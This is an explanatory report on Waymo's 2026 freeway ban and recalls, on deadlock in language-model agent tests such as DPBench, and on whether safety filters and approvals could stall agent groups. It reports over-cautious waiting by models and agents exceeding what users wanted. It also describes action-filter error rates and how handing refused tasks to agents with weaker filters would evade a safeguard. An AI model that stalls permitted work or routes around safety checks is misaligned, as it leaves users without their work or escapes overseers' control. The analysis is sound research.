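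California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred driverless Waymos from the state's freeways on 11 November. It cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because earlier corrective measures had not stopped the cars from entering work zones (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in all its other markets. The company had already halted freeway rides in California once earlier in 2026, according to Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

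On 19 November, Waymo filed two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed lanes had no final remedy by the end of the month, so the company kept the cars off freeways. This prevents further incidents of that type, but it also means the cars can't make freeway trips.

The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a Waymo had obeyed a police officer until something temporarily hid the officer from view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals, so the car apparently moved off when it lost sight of the officer. Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November.

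Neither simple rule is adequate when a car loses sight of an officer directing traffic. If the car keeps obeying the officer's last stop signal, it stays safe when a bus blocks its view, but it waits indefinitely if the officer has left. If it returns to the normal rules, it avoids that wait but may drive into traffic that the officer has just waved through. A human driver would edge forward to look, or watch what the other cars do.

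Federal investigators are also examining why Waymo's cars have kept driving past stopped school buses. The company released a software update in late 2025 to prevent this, but Claims Journal reports that most of the known violations happened after the update.

### Did less caution cause these failures?

After Waymo made its cars less cautious, some of them went where they should not have. The timing suggests that the change was responsible, but a car that fails to recognise a closed lane will enter it however cautious its settings are. A simple model of the decision separates a car's caution from its ability to recognise danger.

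Suppose the software gives every scene a danger score $x$, and the car stops if $x$ exceeds a threshold $c$. Scores for harmless scenes vary around 0 and scores for dangerous ones around $d$, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Then

$$P(\text{needless stop}) = 1-\Phi(c), \qquad P(\text{missed danger}) = \Phi(c-d),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The threshold $c$ represents caution, with a higher value making the car bolder, and $d$ measures how well the car tells danger from harmless oddities. With invented numbers, the results are:

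| Change to the car | $c$ | $d$ | Harmless scenes that stop it | Dangers it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.5 | 3 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Less caution | 2 | 3 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Less caution and better recognition | 2 | 4 | 2.3% | 2.3% |

Making a car less cautious reduces needless stops but more than doubles the share of dangers it misses. If the car also gets better at telling dangerous scenes from harmless ones, both errors become rarer. A company therefore needs better recognition to improve the flow of traffic without giving up safety.

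Ludwick's delivery truck could belong in either of the last two rows. Waymo may have improved recognition, so that the cars judge better when the opposite lane is clear, or reduced caution, so that they accept more risk when they cross the line. The traffic break fits the idea that the cars became bolder in situations where they should have stayed cautious, since a car that has learned to go around obstructions might treat a slow patrol car as one. This is speculation, and neither the DMV, in its stated reasons, nor Waymo, in its description of the recalls, attributes the failures to the assertiveness changes.

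Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 cars in March to 4,488 in November, so the number of mistakes would probably have risen even if each car had driven exactly as before. Incident counts alone therefore can't show whether the company traded caution for flow. A proper test would compare needless stops and wrong entries per million miles before and after each software update. If the rate of needless stops fell while the rate of wrong entries rose, the company would have made that trade.

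### What crash statistics omit

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over the same distance, according to the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, which Fortune reported in November. Anyone who wants to restrict the cars has to weigh this large benefit against the harm they do in other ways. The data end before the freeway incidents of October and November, but Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so including them would have changed the figure little.

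The rate of crashes per mile also fails to capture some dangerous behavior. If a car speeds through a work zone and happens to hit no one, it adds miles but no crash, which slightly improves the average. Blocking an ambulance for ten minutes doesn't change the rate, because the car covers no distance and hits nothing, and any harm the delay causes the patient is not counted as a crash.

An average over millions of miles is also a poor predictor of what happens when many cars fail at once. In the blackout and in Wuhan, the cars that stopped drove very few miles but took up much of the road when other people needed it.

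Counts of these other harms are patchy. San Francisco's records for the day of the blackout cover only ten hours in one city. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found hundreds of incidents in government records, police reports, lawsuits, complaints and videos. That total combines interference with emergency crews with other failures, such as driving into flooded streets, so it does not show how often Waymos block ambulances. City leaders in Austin told CNN that Waymos had obstructed the response to a mass shooting in March, and San Francisco officials said that police often have to deal with stalled cars.

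Waymo replied that such incidents are a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. That is probably true, but the share of rides is a poor measure of this harm. One car in the wrong place can delay a fire engine, and the passengers on the other rides are not the ones harmed by the delay. A useful official count would record how long each car blocked the road and whether it delayed an emergency vehicle.

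### Rules on stalled cars

When Waymo was making its cars bolder in 2025, California police could not cite a car that had no driver. Since July 2026, they have been able to cite the companies. Emergency officials can also declare an area off limits to driverless cars (emergency geofencing). Under Assembly Bill 1777, which California passed in 2024, a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area.

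The time limit makes the rule easy to enforce, because a log of a few minutes is enough to prove a violation. But the limit applies only to the company's instruction, so it does not guarantee that the road will be clear. The cars most likely to be in the way are those that have stopped because they cannot find a way forward or have lost their connection, and these cars may be unable to follow the instruction.

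Other American proposals have made less progress. Officials in Los Angeles reportedly support penalties for robotaxis that block traffic or emergency crews. An Arizona bill that would have required companies to report near misses failed. Those reports could have recorded some mistakes that crash statistics leave out.

China suspended new licences for level 4 vehicles in response to the Wuhan stall, according to Bloomberg's *China Suspends Autonomous Driving Permits After Baidu Outage* (2026). The suspension also stopped companies from expanding or starting new tests, and it affected Baidu's competitors Pony AI and WeRide, whose cars had not been involved. The government told local authorities to review safety more strictly.

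China then unveiled a mandatory national standard on 4 August, which will take effect on 1 July 2027 (Xinhua, *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems*, 2026). Under the June draft, a level 4 system must manage risks without relying on remote assistance for driving (Internet Info Agency, 2026). According to 凤凰网's commentary, it must also find a reasonable course of action by itself if communication becomes unstable or remote assistance fails.

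Such a requirement addresses both the backlog in San Francisco and the loss of contact that probably stopped the cars in Wuhan. Its effect depends on what inspectors accept as reasonable. If they accept a stop in the fast lane, a whole fleet could still block an expressway without breaking the standard. The draft requires inspectors to assess each model's minimal-risk strategy before approving the model, so they could reject such a stop. Models that already have approval get a further 13 months to comply, until 1 August 2028.

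## Language-model agents sharing resources: tests from 2025 and 2026

Several software agents built on language models may need the same file, database record or user account. If two agents each lock one file and then wait for the other's, they are in a circular wait and neither can continue. Most of the evidence on whether such agents get stuck comes from small artificial games.

### How several agents work together

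A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a program gives it instructions, shows it the results of earlier steps and carries out the actions it requests, such as editing a file or querying a database. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task in different roles, such as planning, writing code and checking the code.

The designer also has to decide how the agents interact. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists the main choices: who may send messages to whom, who has authority over which decision, when agents wait for each other, how to combine their outputs, when to stop, and what to do after a failure. These agents usually write to each other in ordinary language instead of the fixed message formats that conventional programs use, so an agent waiting for a particular item may receive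 something that only resembles it.

In many systems the agents share a workspace, so one can open a file that another has written. Agents that act for different people or companies may share only messages. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, put each agent in its own closed environment with private documents and gave it tools to look up other agents, send them messages and wait for replies. A lead agent could also submit the finished work. To avoid waiting forever for a silent agent, an agent could set a time limit, after which the tool returned a notice and the agent could do something else.

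### Five philosophers played by one model

DPBench, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari released in February 2026, tests language models on the dining philosophers problem. Five copies of the same model play the philosophers. At each step, a philosopher learns which forks it holds, whether the forks beside it are free and how many meals it has eaten. It then replies with brief reasoning and one of four actions: grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release its forks, or wait. The standard instructions ask the philosophers to avoid deadlock, eat as many meals as possible as a group and share them fairly.

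In one version, all five act at once, so each has to choose before it sees what the others do. In the other, they take turns and each sees the current state of the table.

An episode counts as deadlocked if every philosopher holds exactly one fork, which is the classic circular wait. It also counts if the group makes no progress for a set number of steps, even if someone could have picked up a free fork.

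| Player | Episodes per version | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when they take turns | Meals per step when all act at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 60% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 25% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 76.7% | 0% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0% | 0.15 |
| Random choice of action | 30 | 13.3% | 0% | 0.30 |

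When all philosophers acted at once, every model deadlocked more often than random play. The difference was clear for four of the five models, but for GPT-5.2 it may be due to chance, since that model deadlocked in five of 20 episodes (25%).

Random players have an advantage in avoiding deadlock because they rarely all do the same thing. Copies of one model that receive nearly identical descriptions tend to choose alike. Lehmann and Rabin's philosophers broke this symmetry by tossing coins. Taking turns also breaks it, since each philosopher can react to what the previous one did. Random players still ate fewer meals per step than GPT-5.2, Claude or Grok, so a low deadlock rate doesn't mean that a group is productive.

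### Too much waiting

Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 12 of 20 episodes when the philosophers took turns, while three of the other models never did. In its deadlocked episodes, about 36% of its actions were waits, compared with 11% for Gemini in episodes without deadlock. Almost all the other actions in these episodes were failed attempts to grab a fork. No philosopher ever held two forks or put one down.

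Hasan and BusiReddyGari classify these as timeouts, not circular waits. At least one fork must have been free, because five philosophers who hold at most one fork each can take all five only if everyone holds one, which would be a circular wait. When a fork is free, somebody can always get a meal. If nobody holds a fork, any philosopher can pick up two. If some philosophers hold one, at least one of them can pick up a second, because they could all be blocked only if all five forks were taken. The rules of the game therefore did not keep these groups stuck.

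Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that Claude tends to wait by default when it plays in turns, and they saw a milder form of this in Grok. Their comparison is weak because it sets Claude's failed episodes against Gemini's successful ones. Any player has more reason to wait once a game has stalled, so the standstill may have caused some of the waiting. Comparing Claude's own failed and successful episodes, or only the first few moves, would be a better test. The researchers expect that instructions against waiting, or more randomness in the model's replies, would reduce the deadlocks, but they did not try either.

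Of all the DPBench results, this is the closest to over-caution, since a robot that freezes in a crowd also leaves a usable path untaken. But none of the moves could harm anyone, and no refusal, filter or human approval step kept the model from taking a fork. Claude may have waited because the instructions named avoiding deadlock as the first goal, which would make the waiting a misguided precaution, but nobody has tested this. The result shows that a language model can hold up a group by waiting, but not whether safety measures make it do so.

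The sample is also small, and with 20 episodes the 95% confidence interval for Claude's deadlock rate runs from 39% to 78%. Newer versions have since replaced all the models in the table.

### What changed the outcome

Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the rules, mostly for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had the most room to improve. In all of these episodes, the philosophers acted at the same time.

| Change | Episodes | Deadlock | Meals per step |
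|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |
| One round of messages | 30 | 86.7% | 0.14 |
| Three rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 0% | 0.56 |
| Five rounds of messages before acting | 20 | 5% | 0.53 |
| A rule on which fork to take first | 20 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Advice to wait a turn or two sometimes | 20 | 0% | 0.28 |
| Advice to predict the neighbours' moves | 20 | 5% | 0.59 |
| Memory of the last five steps | 20 | 90% | 0.27 |
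| Instructions that state no goal | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| Ten philosophers instead of five | 30 | 10% | 1.11 |

Under the fork rule, even-numbered philosophers take the right fork first and odd-numbered ones take the left. A circular wait requires every philosopher to hold the fork on the same side, so it cannot happen if they all follow the rule. The experiment therefore tested whether Gemini follows such a rule, and Gemini did so consistently enough that the number of meals per step did not vary between episodes.

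The effect of messages depends on when they arrive. In the one-round version, philosophers are prompted to give a message and an action in the same reply, so a philosopher's plan apparently reaches its neighbours after they have all moved. In the three- and five-round versions, the philosophers discuss first and act later, which Hasan and BusiReddyGari think gives them time to settle on different plans. The result for memory fits their explanation, because a record of past steps gives no philosopher a reason to act differently from the others. However, the discussion takes four to five times as many model calls per episode.

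Advice to wait occasionally also removed the deadlocks, although waiting seems to have been Claude's problem. Presumably, philosophers who pause at different times don't all reach for forks at once. The advice also made the group slow, with fewer meals per step than random players. Hasan and BusiReddyGari attribute this to an asymmetric rule that makes philosopher 0 miss some meals, but the prompt they print contains no such rule, so the waiting itself is a more likely reason.

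The paper attributes the lower deadlock rate at the larger table to chance, since a full circle of ten is harder to reach than a full circle of five. If the philosophers choose independently, the chance that ten of them get into a circular wait at a given step is the square of the chance for five. If the 90% deadlock rate for five came from a single step, the rate for ten would be 81%, far above the 10% observed. If it instead built up over 30 steps with a 7.4% risk each, the rate for ten would be roughly 15%. The explanation is therefore plausible if the groups of five usually got stuck after several attempts. Llama's deadlock rate also fell at the larger table, from 76.7% to 16.7%.

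Adding agents won't always help. At a round table, deadlock requires every agent to be waiting for its neighbor. When agents share files in a less regular pattern, just two or three can deadlock by waiting for one another, and adding agents creates more opportunities for this to happen.

### Newer models on a similar test

Later in the year, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models in a different version of the game. Five philosophers take turns in random order for five rounds. Picking up each fork and eating are separate actions, so a meal takes three turns. Nobody can eat more than once, so a table can reach at most five meals. Each model played 30 episodes.

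| Model | Deadlock | Average meals per episode | Share of actions spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 10% | 2.6 | 23% |
| Grok 4.2 | 10% | 1.9 | 29% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 2.2 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53% | 1.4 | 11% |
| Mistral-Small 24B | 17% | 0 | 6% |

Claude's drop from 60% to 10% may overstate its improvement, because this test counts only circular waits, and most or all of the older model's deadlocks may have been timeouts. The number of meals is better evidence. Claude Opus 4.7 ate more than any other model, so waiting evidently did not paralyse it. Among the first four models in the table, the two that waited most also deadlocked least, but four models are too few to establish a pattern, and the game described waiting to them as a way to avoid deadlock.

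GPT-5.4's 53% is also hard to compare with GPT-5.2's perfect record in turn-taking, because the games differ in their instructions, actions and length. GPT-5.4's deadlock rate depended strongly on the number of philosophers. Hasan and BusiReddyGari's scores for fifteen philosophers imply a rate of at most 14%.

Mistral-Small avoided deadlock in 25 of 30 episodes, but no philosopher ever ate. The model seldom waited, so it must have spent most of its turns on other moves that did not lead to eating. This may have been a livelock, with philosophers repeatedly picking up forks and putting them down.

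The game's scoring formula hid this failure. A table earns 1 point for ending without deadlock and up to half a point for meals, minus small penalties for waiting and unequal shares. Mistral-Small scored 0.83, nearly as much as Claude's 0.87. Another model scored 1.0, higher than both, even though the software could not read its replies as actions, much as a parked robot would pass a test of collision avoidance.

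After the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a smaller model, with this formula, its deadlock rate rose from 87% to 90% and it ate fewer meals. A single training run can't show that the formula caused these changes, but the result gives developers a reason to reward meals directly.

### Agents that have to agree

Groups can also stall when they share no resource. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random number between 0 and 50 and asked the group to settle on one of them. No agent had a reason to prefer any number. In every round, each agent announced a number with a justification and then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

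With no saboteurs in the group, only 41.6% of runs ended in a valid agreement. Most failures were timeouts, and wrong agreements were rare. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of runs and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Both are small by current standards, so stronger models may do much better. Unlike the philosophers, these agents did worse in larger groups, and their success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

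Groups of Qwen3-14B agents reached agreement less often when their instructions warned that malicious agents might be present, although none were. They agreed in 59.1% of runs with the warning, compared with 75.4% without it, and took about twice as long. The gap may overstate the effect of the warning, because the other instructions assured the agents that everybody was honest. Testing instructions that didn't mention malicious or honest agents would separate the effect of suspicion from that of reassurance.

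*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) reports that groups of language models can fail to agree even when fewer than a third of them are malicious, a case in which a suitable algorithm is guaranteed to succeed. As with the fork rule, adding a classical algorithm helped. Putting classical consensus filters around the models restored agreement when every agent could communicate with every other.

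### Stalling in larger systems

Games with forks and numbers leave out most of the work agents do. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied failures in seven multi-agent frameworks. They defined 14 types of failure from 150 recorded runs, and human annotators agreed closely on how to apply them. Their dataset has more than 1,600 labelled runs.

Two of the types involve agents that keep working without making progress. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses the same classification, gives rates of 15.7% for agents that repeat completed steps and 12.4% for agents that fail to notice when the task is complete. It gives 6.2% for stopping too early. The paper presents these as rates for its own agents, but they appear to be Cemri and colleagues' figures for the seven frameworks. The percentages have also changed between revisions of the classification,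 so *Maat* (2026), a paper on supervising agent teams, leaves them out.

Repeated steps are closer to livelock than to deadlock, and they may often be harmless. An agent that checks the same log twice, for example, may be exploring. In runs with Gemini 3 Flash, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* found repetition in 71% of successful runs and 59% of failed ones.

Shekkizhar and colleagues found clearer examples in more than 2,500 runs with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. Some agents kept asking a teammate for the same item after learning that it was unavailable. In teams that new specialists joined over time, these requests could grow into a loop of enquiries that kept the team from ever submitting its work. The researchers call some of these cases deadlocks, but agents that keep sending messages are in a livelock.

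Lead agents also routinely made the opposite mistake of submitting their work before other agents had replied, and did so more often in larger teams. Shekkizhar and colleagues point out that current systems offer no way to distinguish a request still in progress from a deadlock. An agent that receives no reply can wait, possibly forever, or go ahead without the answer. A time limit ends the wait, but the agent still can't tell whether it should have waited longer.

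### Agent programs that cannot deadlock

ZipperGen, a system presented in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026), lets a designer prevent one class of standstill before any agent runs. The designer writes the whole workflow as one program, and ZipperGen derives a separate program for each agent. The approach is based on message sequence charts, a standard type of diagram in which each agent has a vertical line and arrows between the lines represent messages.

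In the common program, a single instruction covers both sending and receiving a message, such as the planner sending the plan to the executor, so nobody can write a receiving step without the matching sending step. Every choice and loop also has an owner, the one agent that decides which branch to take or whether to repeat.

Suppose a planner can choose whether to ask a reviewer to comment on a plan, and an orchestrator combines any comments with the executor's result. If the planner skips the review and the orchestrator doesn't know, the orchestrator may wait forever for comments. ZipperGen prevents this by having the planner tell every agent involved in either branch, with an added message, which branch it chose. It does the same at each pass through a loop.

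Bollig and colleagues proved that the derived programs are free of deadlock and checked the proof by computer. Let $D$ stand for the agents' programs together. Their definition is

$$\forall M \in \mathrm{Partial}(D)\;\; \exists M' \in \mathrm{Complete}(D):\; M \preceq M',$$

where $M \preceq M'$ means that the complete run $M'$ continues the partial run $M$. However far the agents have got, they can still finish. This has the same form as Alpern and Schneider's definition of liveness.

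The theorem guarantees that finishing remains possible. The agents will actually finish only if every loop ends and every model, tool or person answers. In one of the paper's examples, two models compare medical diagnoses until they agree. The designer includes a counter to limit the number of rounds, and if the models still disagree, the program returns "unknown". A single model call that never returns would still stop everything. Bollig and colleagues leave such calls, and the time limits needed to deal with them, to future work.

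The proof also does not cover what happens inside a step. If two agents' tools each lock a file and wait for the file the other has locked, neither step finishes, and the message chart cannot prevent this. For the proof to cover the forks in the dining philosophers problem, a designer would have to represent picking up and returning a fork as messages in the workflow.

The models alone determine the content of the answers. In a small test, six older models had to write workflows for an arithmetic problem, with instructions to return 0 if it involved a division by zero. Three never produced a valid workflow in up to eight attempts per run, and ZipperGen rejected these attempts before running anything. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten runs. All ten workflows ran to the end, but four gave the wrong result.

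## Could safeguards paralyse groups of AI agents? The evidence in 2026

ZipperGen's proof covers the messages between agents, but a safeguard can also stop an agent. A safeguard can be a trained refusal, an automatic filter, a permission check or a required human approval. Safeguards are meant to prevent harmful actions, and an agent that does nothing usually satisfies them, just as a parked robot satisfies a rule against collisions.

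A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless action. It may delay only one agent, but it can stop a group if many agents encounter it at once or if the others need the blocked agent's output.

### Where each safeguard can halt work

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a company that uses software agents to help take on new employees. A human-resources agent coordinates with IT agents, which set up accounts, and finance agents, which set up payroll. Each of the four safeguards could interrupt this work in a different way.

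A trained refusal comes from the model itself. Suppose the human-resources agent asks an IT agent to open a former employee's mailbox for the successor. The IT agent mistakes the request for an attempt to steal an account and refuses. The refusal is ordinary text, so a badly written program may pass it on as the finished result. The human-resources agent may also keep rephrasing the request, which would be a livelock.

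An automatic filter is a separate program, often a smaller model, that reads an agent's inputs or proposed actions and blocks those it rates as dangerous. If the filter returns only an error message, the agent has no information about what to change.

A permission check compares the proposed action with a list of rights. If an agent may read the payroll database but not write to it, the check will block every write it attempts. Somebody with authority has to change the rights or do the work instead.

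A required human approval can halt work even if nobody considers the action unsafe. For example, an agent might prepare a payment and then wait for a manager who is in a meeting.

### How often safeguards block harmless actions

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested an automatic filter that checks what users send to a chatbot and what it replies, mainly to prevent help with chemical and biological weapons. To measure false positives, they ran the filter on real traffic, where it raised the share of refusals by 0.38 percentage points. This is a small increase for chatbot users, who can rephrase a refused question, but it does not show how often the filter would interrupt an agent during a long task.

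Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports error rates for a filter that decides which actions an AI agent may take. Claude Code is a program in which the model Claude edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. It originally asked for permission before many of these actions, and users approved 93% of the requests. In auto mode, the filter makes most of these decisions. On real traffic, it blocked about 0.4% of harmless actions. It also failed to block about 17% of a small set of real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

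Because harmful actions are rare, most of a filter's blocks can be mistakes even if its error rate is low. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are harmful. A filter with these error rates blocks about 8 of the harmful actions and 40 of the harmless ones, so five out of six blocks are mistakes. The error rate also doesn't measure how much harm the 8 correct blocks prevented.

When the filter blocks an action in auto mode, the agent is told and must look for a safer way to continue the task, without trying to get around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in total, the program stops and asks the user, or ends the session if no user is present. At an error rate of 0.4%, three independent false positives in a row would occur about once in 16 million sets of three actions. If the filter blocks harmless work three times in a row, the errors are therefore almost certainly related, for instance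 because the filter misunderstands the whole project.

Safety tests that count only successful attacks would miss all of this. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of the safety-testing company's results, includes tests of how well safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical weapons. These attempts succeeded 1.4% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score of 0%. Tests also need to count the harmless requests that safeguards block, to show whether the safeguards are selective.

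### First illustration: a chain of fifty steps

Suppose a task consists of 50 steps, and a safeguard has a 2% chance of wrongly blocking each one. The numbers are invented. If the errors are independent and any block ends the task, the chance of finishing is

$$(1-0.02)^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

A safeguard that is right about harmless steps 98% of the time therefore stops almost two-thirds of harmless tasks. If ten agents each have to complete such a chain before anyone can use the result, there are 500 steps that could fail:

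| False positives per step | One agent finishes 50 steps | All ten agents finish |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 36% | 0.004% |
| 0.4% | 82% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 61% |

The second row uses the same error rate as Claude Code's filter, but it does not predict that program's results, because its agents can continue after a block. If a blocked agent finds another permitted route nine times out of ten, a 2% false-positive rate gives only a 0.2% chance per step that the task ends. The chance of finishing 50 steps then rises from 36% to 90%. Cutting the filter's false-positive rate tenfold would have the same effect.

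The assumption that errors are independent also matters. Suppose the filter makes all its errors on one type of project, blocking every step in 2% of tasks and none in the rest. The average error rate per step is still 2%, but 98% of tasks finish.

Related errors can help or harm a group of agents. If 100 agents work on separate chains with independent errors, about 36 finish, and at least one is almost certain to. But if one faulty filter update makes every agent's work look dangerous, all 100 stop together. An error rate averaged over a year would not distinguish these cases.

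### Second illustration: a thousand agents and one approval desk

Suppose 1,000 agents together send 10 approval requests a minute to staff who can clear 13. These numbers are invented as well. The queue is stable, because the staff work faster than the requests arrive. If requests arrive at random and the approval desk works like a single fast clerk, an average request takes

$$\frac{1}{13-10}\text{ minutes} = 20\text{ seconds}.$$

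Now a certificate that all the agents use expires, and each agent asks for permission to continue without it. If the rate rises to 50 requests a minute, the backlog initially grows by 37 a minute. After ten minutes it would contain 370, and a new request would wait about 28 minutes.

How the backlog grows depends on what the agents do while they wait. If they turn to other work and keep sending requests, it continues to grow at the same rate and reaches 1,110 requests after half an hour. Once requests return to their normal rate, the staff can handle only three more a minute than arrive, so they need more than six hours to clear the backlog.

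If each agent instead stops until it gets an answer, the growth slows, because a stopped agent sends no further requests. Let $q$ be the number of agents waiting. The other $1000-q$ agents each send 0.05 requests a minute during the surge, so

$$\frac{dq}{dt} = 0.05\,(1000-q) - 13, \qquad q(t) = 740\left(1-e^{-0.05t}\right).$$

About 575 agents are waiting after half an hour. If the surge continues, the number levels off at 740, nearly three-quarters of the group, and each of them waits 57 minutes. If the surge ends after half an hour, clearing the backlog takes another 107 minutes.

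The staff could try to work faster. If 13 people normally spend a minute on each request, they would have to cut that to about 16 seconds to clear 50 a minute. KopalniaWiedzy.pl's *Jak ludzie kontrolują AI?* reports a warning from AI ethics researchers Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi that human approval will not work as a safeguard unless designers and users change their habits. Staff who clear a backlog by approving everything let the agents continue, but they are no longer checking the requests. The 93% approval rate among Claude Code users does not prove that they were careless, since most of the actions may have been harmless, but approving so many gave them little reason to expect a dangerous one.

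A time limit has the same weakness if the system treats silence as approval, because requests then go through unchecked when the desk is overloaded. Treating silence as refusal keeps the check, but tasks fail when the desk doesn't answer in time.

The thousand requests in this example all concern the same certificate, so one person can examine the problem once and answer them together. This was not possible for the driverless cars in the San Francisco blackout, because a remote assistant had to consider the traffic at each junction. However, if a joint answer is wrong, it affects all the agents.

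### How far the comparison with robots holds

Groups of software agents share two weaknesses with groups of robots. The first is symmetry, because a company may run hundreds of copies of one model with the same instructions and rules. Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, but that randomness did not stop the identical philosophers in DPBench from deadlocking.

The second weakness is that a common cause can make many agents fail together. Reid and colleagues call it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models all go wrong on the same inputs. A shared filter adds another common cause, even if the agents use different models. When Cruise's cars lost contact with their server, they all used the same fallback, and a thousand agents behind one faulty filter would also all react in the same way.

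Software agents can also avoid or escape deadlock in ways that robots cannot. Two agents can each work on a copy of a file and merge the results later, but two robots cannot stand in the same place. Working on copies removes mutual exclusion, one of the four conditions for deadlock. A stuck agent can tell the others what it is waiting for, stop waiting after a set time, or hand its work to somebody else. It can often undo its actions, whereas a car that has entered a junction has to drive out.

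These advantages are smaller where safeguards matter most. Designers usually require approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as a payment, a deletion or an email to a customer. Two agents also cannot make separate copies of a bank balance and both spend it.

Handing a blocked task to another agent helps only if the same obstacle doesn't stop the new agent. If the new agent uses the same model behind the same filter, the filter will probably block it too. If it succeeds because its filter is weaker, the group has evaded the safeguard. A system that automatically passes refused tasks around until some agent accepts them would make the group careless even if its individual agents are careful.

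Exchanging messages doesn't guarantee that agents will make progress either. Reid and colleagues list conversational loops among the failures that can disrupt a group. Agents can politely explain to each other why they are waiting without settling which of them goes first.

### Which standstills are likely?

The four kinds of standstill differ in how well they carry over to agents with safeguards.

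A backlog of requests to humans is the problem that carries over most easily from vehicles to AI agents. Requests pile up in the same way whether cars or software agents send them, even if no filter is faulty and the models behave normally. A backlog forms when many agents depend on a limited number of people and some event makes the agents ask at once. A company with a few agents, or one that requires approval only for rare actions, faces little risk. For a company with thousands of agents, normal waiting times are a poor guide to the effects of a surge.

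Single agents are likely to freeze, since every safeguard has false positives. When a safeguard wrongly blocks an action, an agent with few tools may have no other permitted way to do its task. Whether the whole group stops depends on the frozen agent's role. Reid and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which a central orchestrator gives tasks to specialised agents. If a specialist freezes, the orchestrator can assign the work to another or ask a person. If the orchestrator freezes, the specialists receive no further tasks, even though no safeguard has blocked them.

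Two reasonable permission checks can create a circular wait. In the company that takes on new employees, the IT agent might have a rule against opening an account for anyone without a payroll number. The finance agent might have a rule against issuing a payroll number to anyone without a company email address, which it uses as proof of identity. Either rule would work alone, but together they prevent every new employee from getting an account or a payroll number, even though neither agent has made an error.

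A designer can find this loop before any agent runs by drawing an arrow from each requirement to what it depends on. The loop is harder to find when the rules come from different departments or when an agent decides what it needs during the task. Agents that recognise the loop can report it, but reporting it does not permit them to break either rule.

Safeguards can also make an existing circular wait harder to resolve. One way to end a deadlock is to take a resource away from the agent holding it. A sensible safety rule against stopping another agent's program or removing its file locks prevents damage to other people's work, but it also rules out this remedy.

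The analogy between robots and AI agents is weakest for undesired equilibria. The theorems about control barrier functions depend on the geometry of continuous motion. A choice between editing a file and sending a message has no comparable distance, direction or curvature, so the proofs do not apply to it.

The robot's filter replaces a blocked command with the closest one it allows, even if a larger detour would reach the goal. An AI agent might do something loosely similar by making small changes to a blocked command and resubmitting it when it needs a different method. Whether it gets stuck this way depends on how well it can plan. Since these agents can reconsider the whole task after each block, there is no reason to think that getting stuck is mathematically inevitable.

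None of this is a recorded case of safeguards stalling a group. DPBench recorded deadlocks, but they involved no safeguards. Reid and colleagues describe six ways groups of agents can fail, and a halt caused by the group's own safeguards is not among them. The omission is only weak evidence that such halts don't happen, because the paper dates from 2025, when companies were only starting to use such groups.

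The argument that safeguards could paralyse a group of AI agents currently rests on arithmetic, analogy and errors measured in single systems. A convincing case would need logs showing which safeguard blocked each agent, whether the blocked actions were harmless, and what the remaining agents were waiting for. It would also need a comparison with the same agents doing the same tasks without the safeguards, since groups of agents also stall for other reasons.

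### Agents that press on

In many of the failures recorded in 2026, agents met an obstacle or a boundary and continued when they should have stopped.

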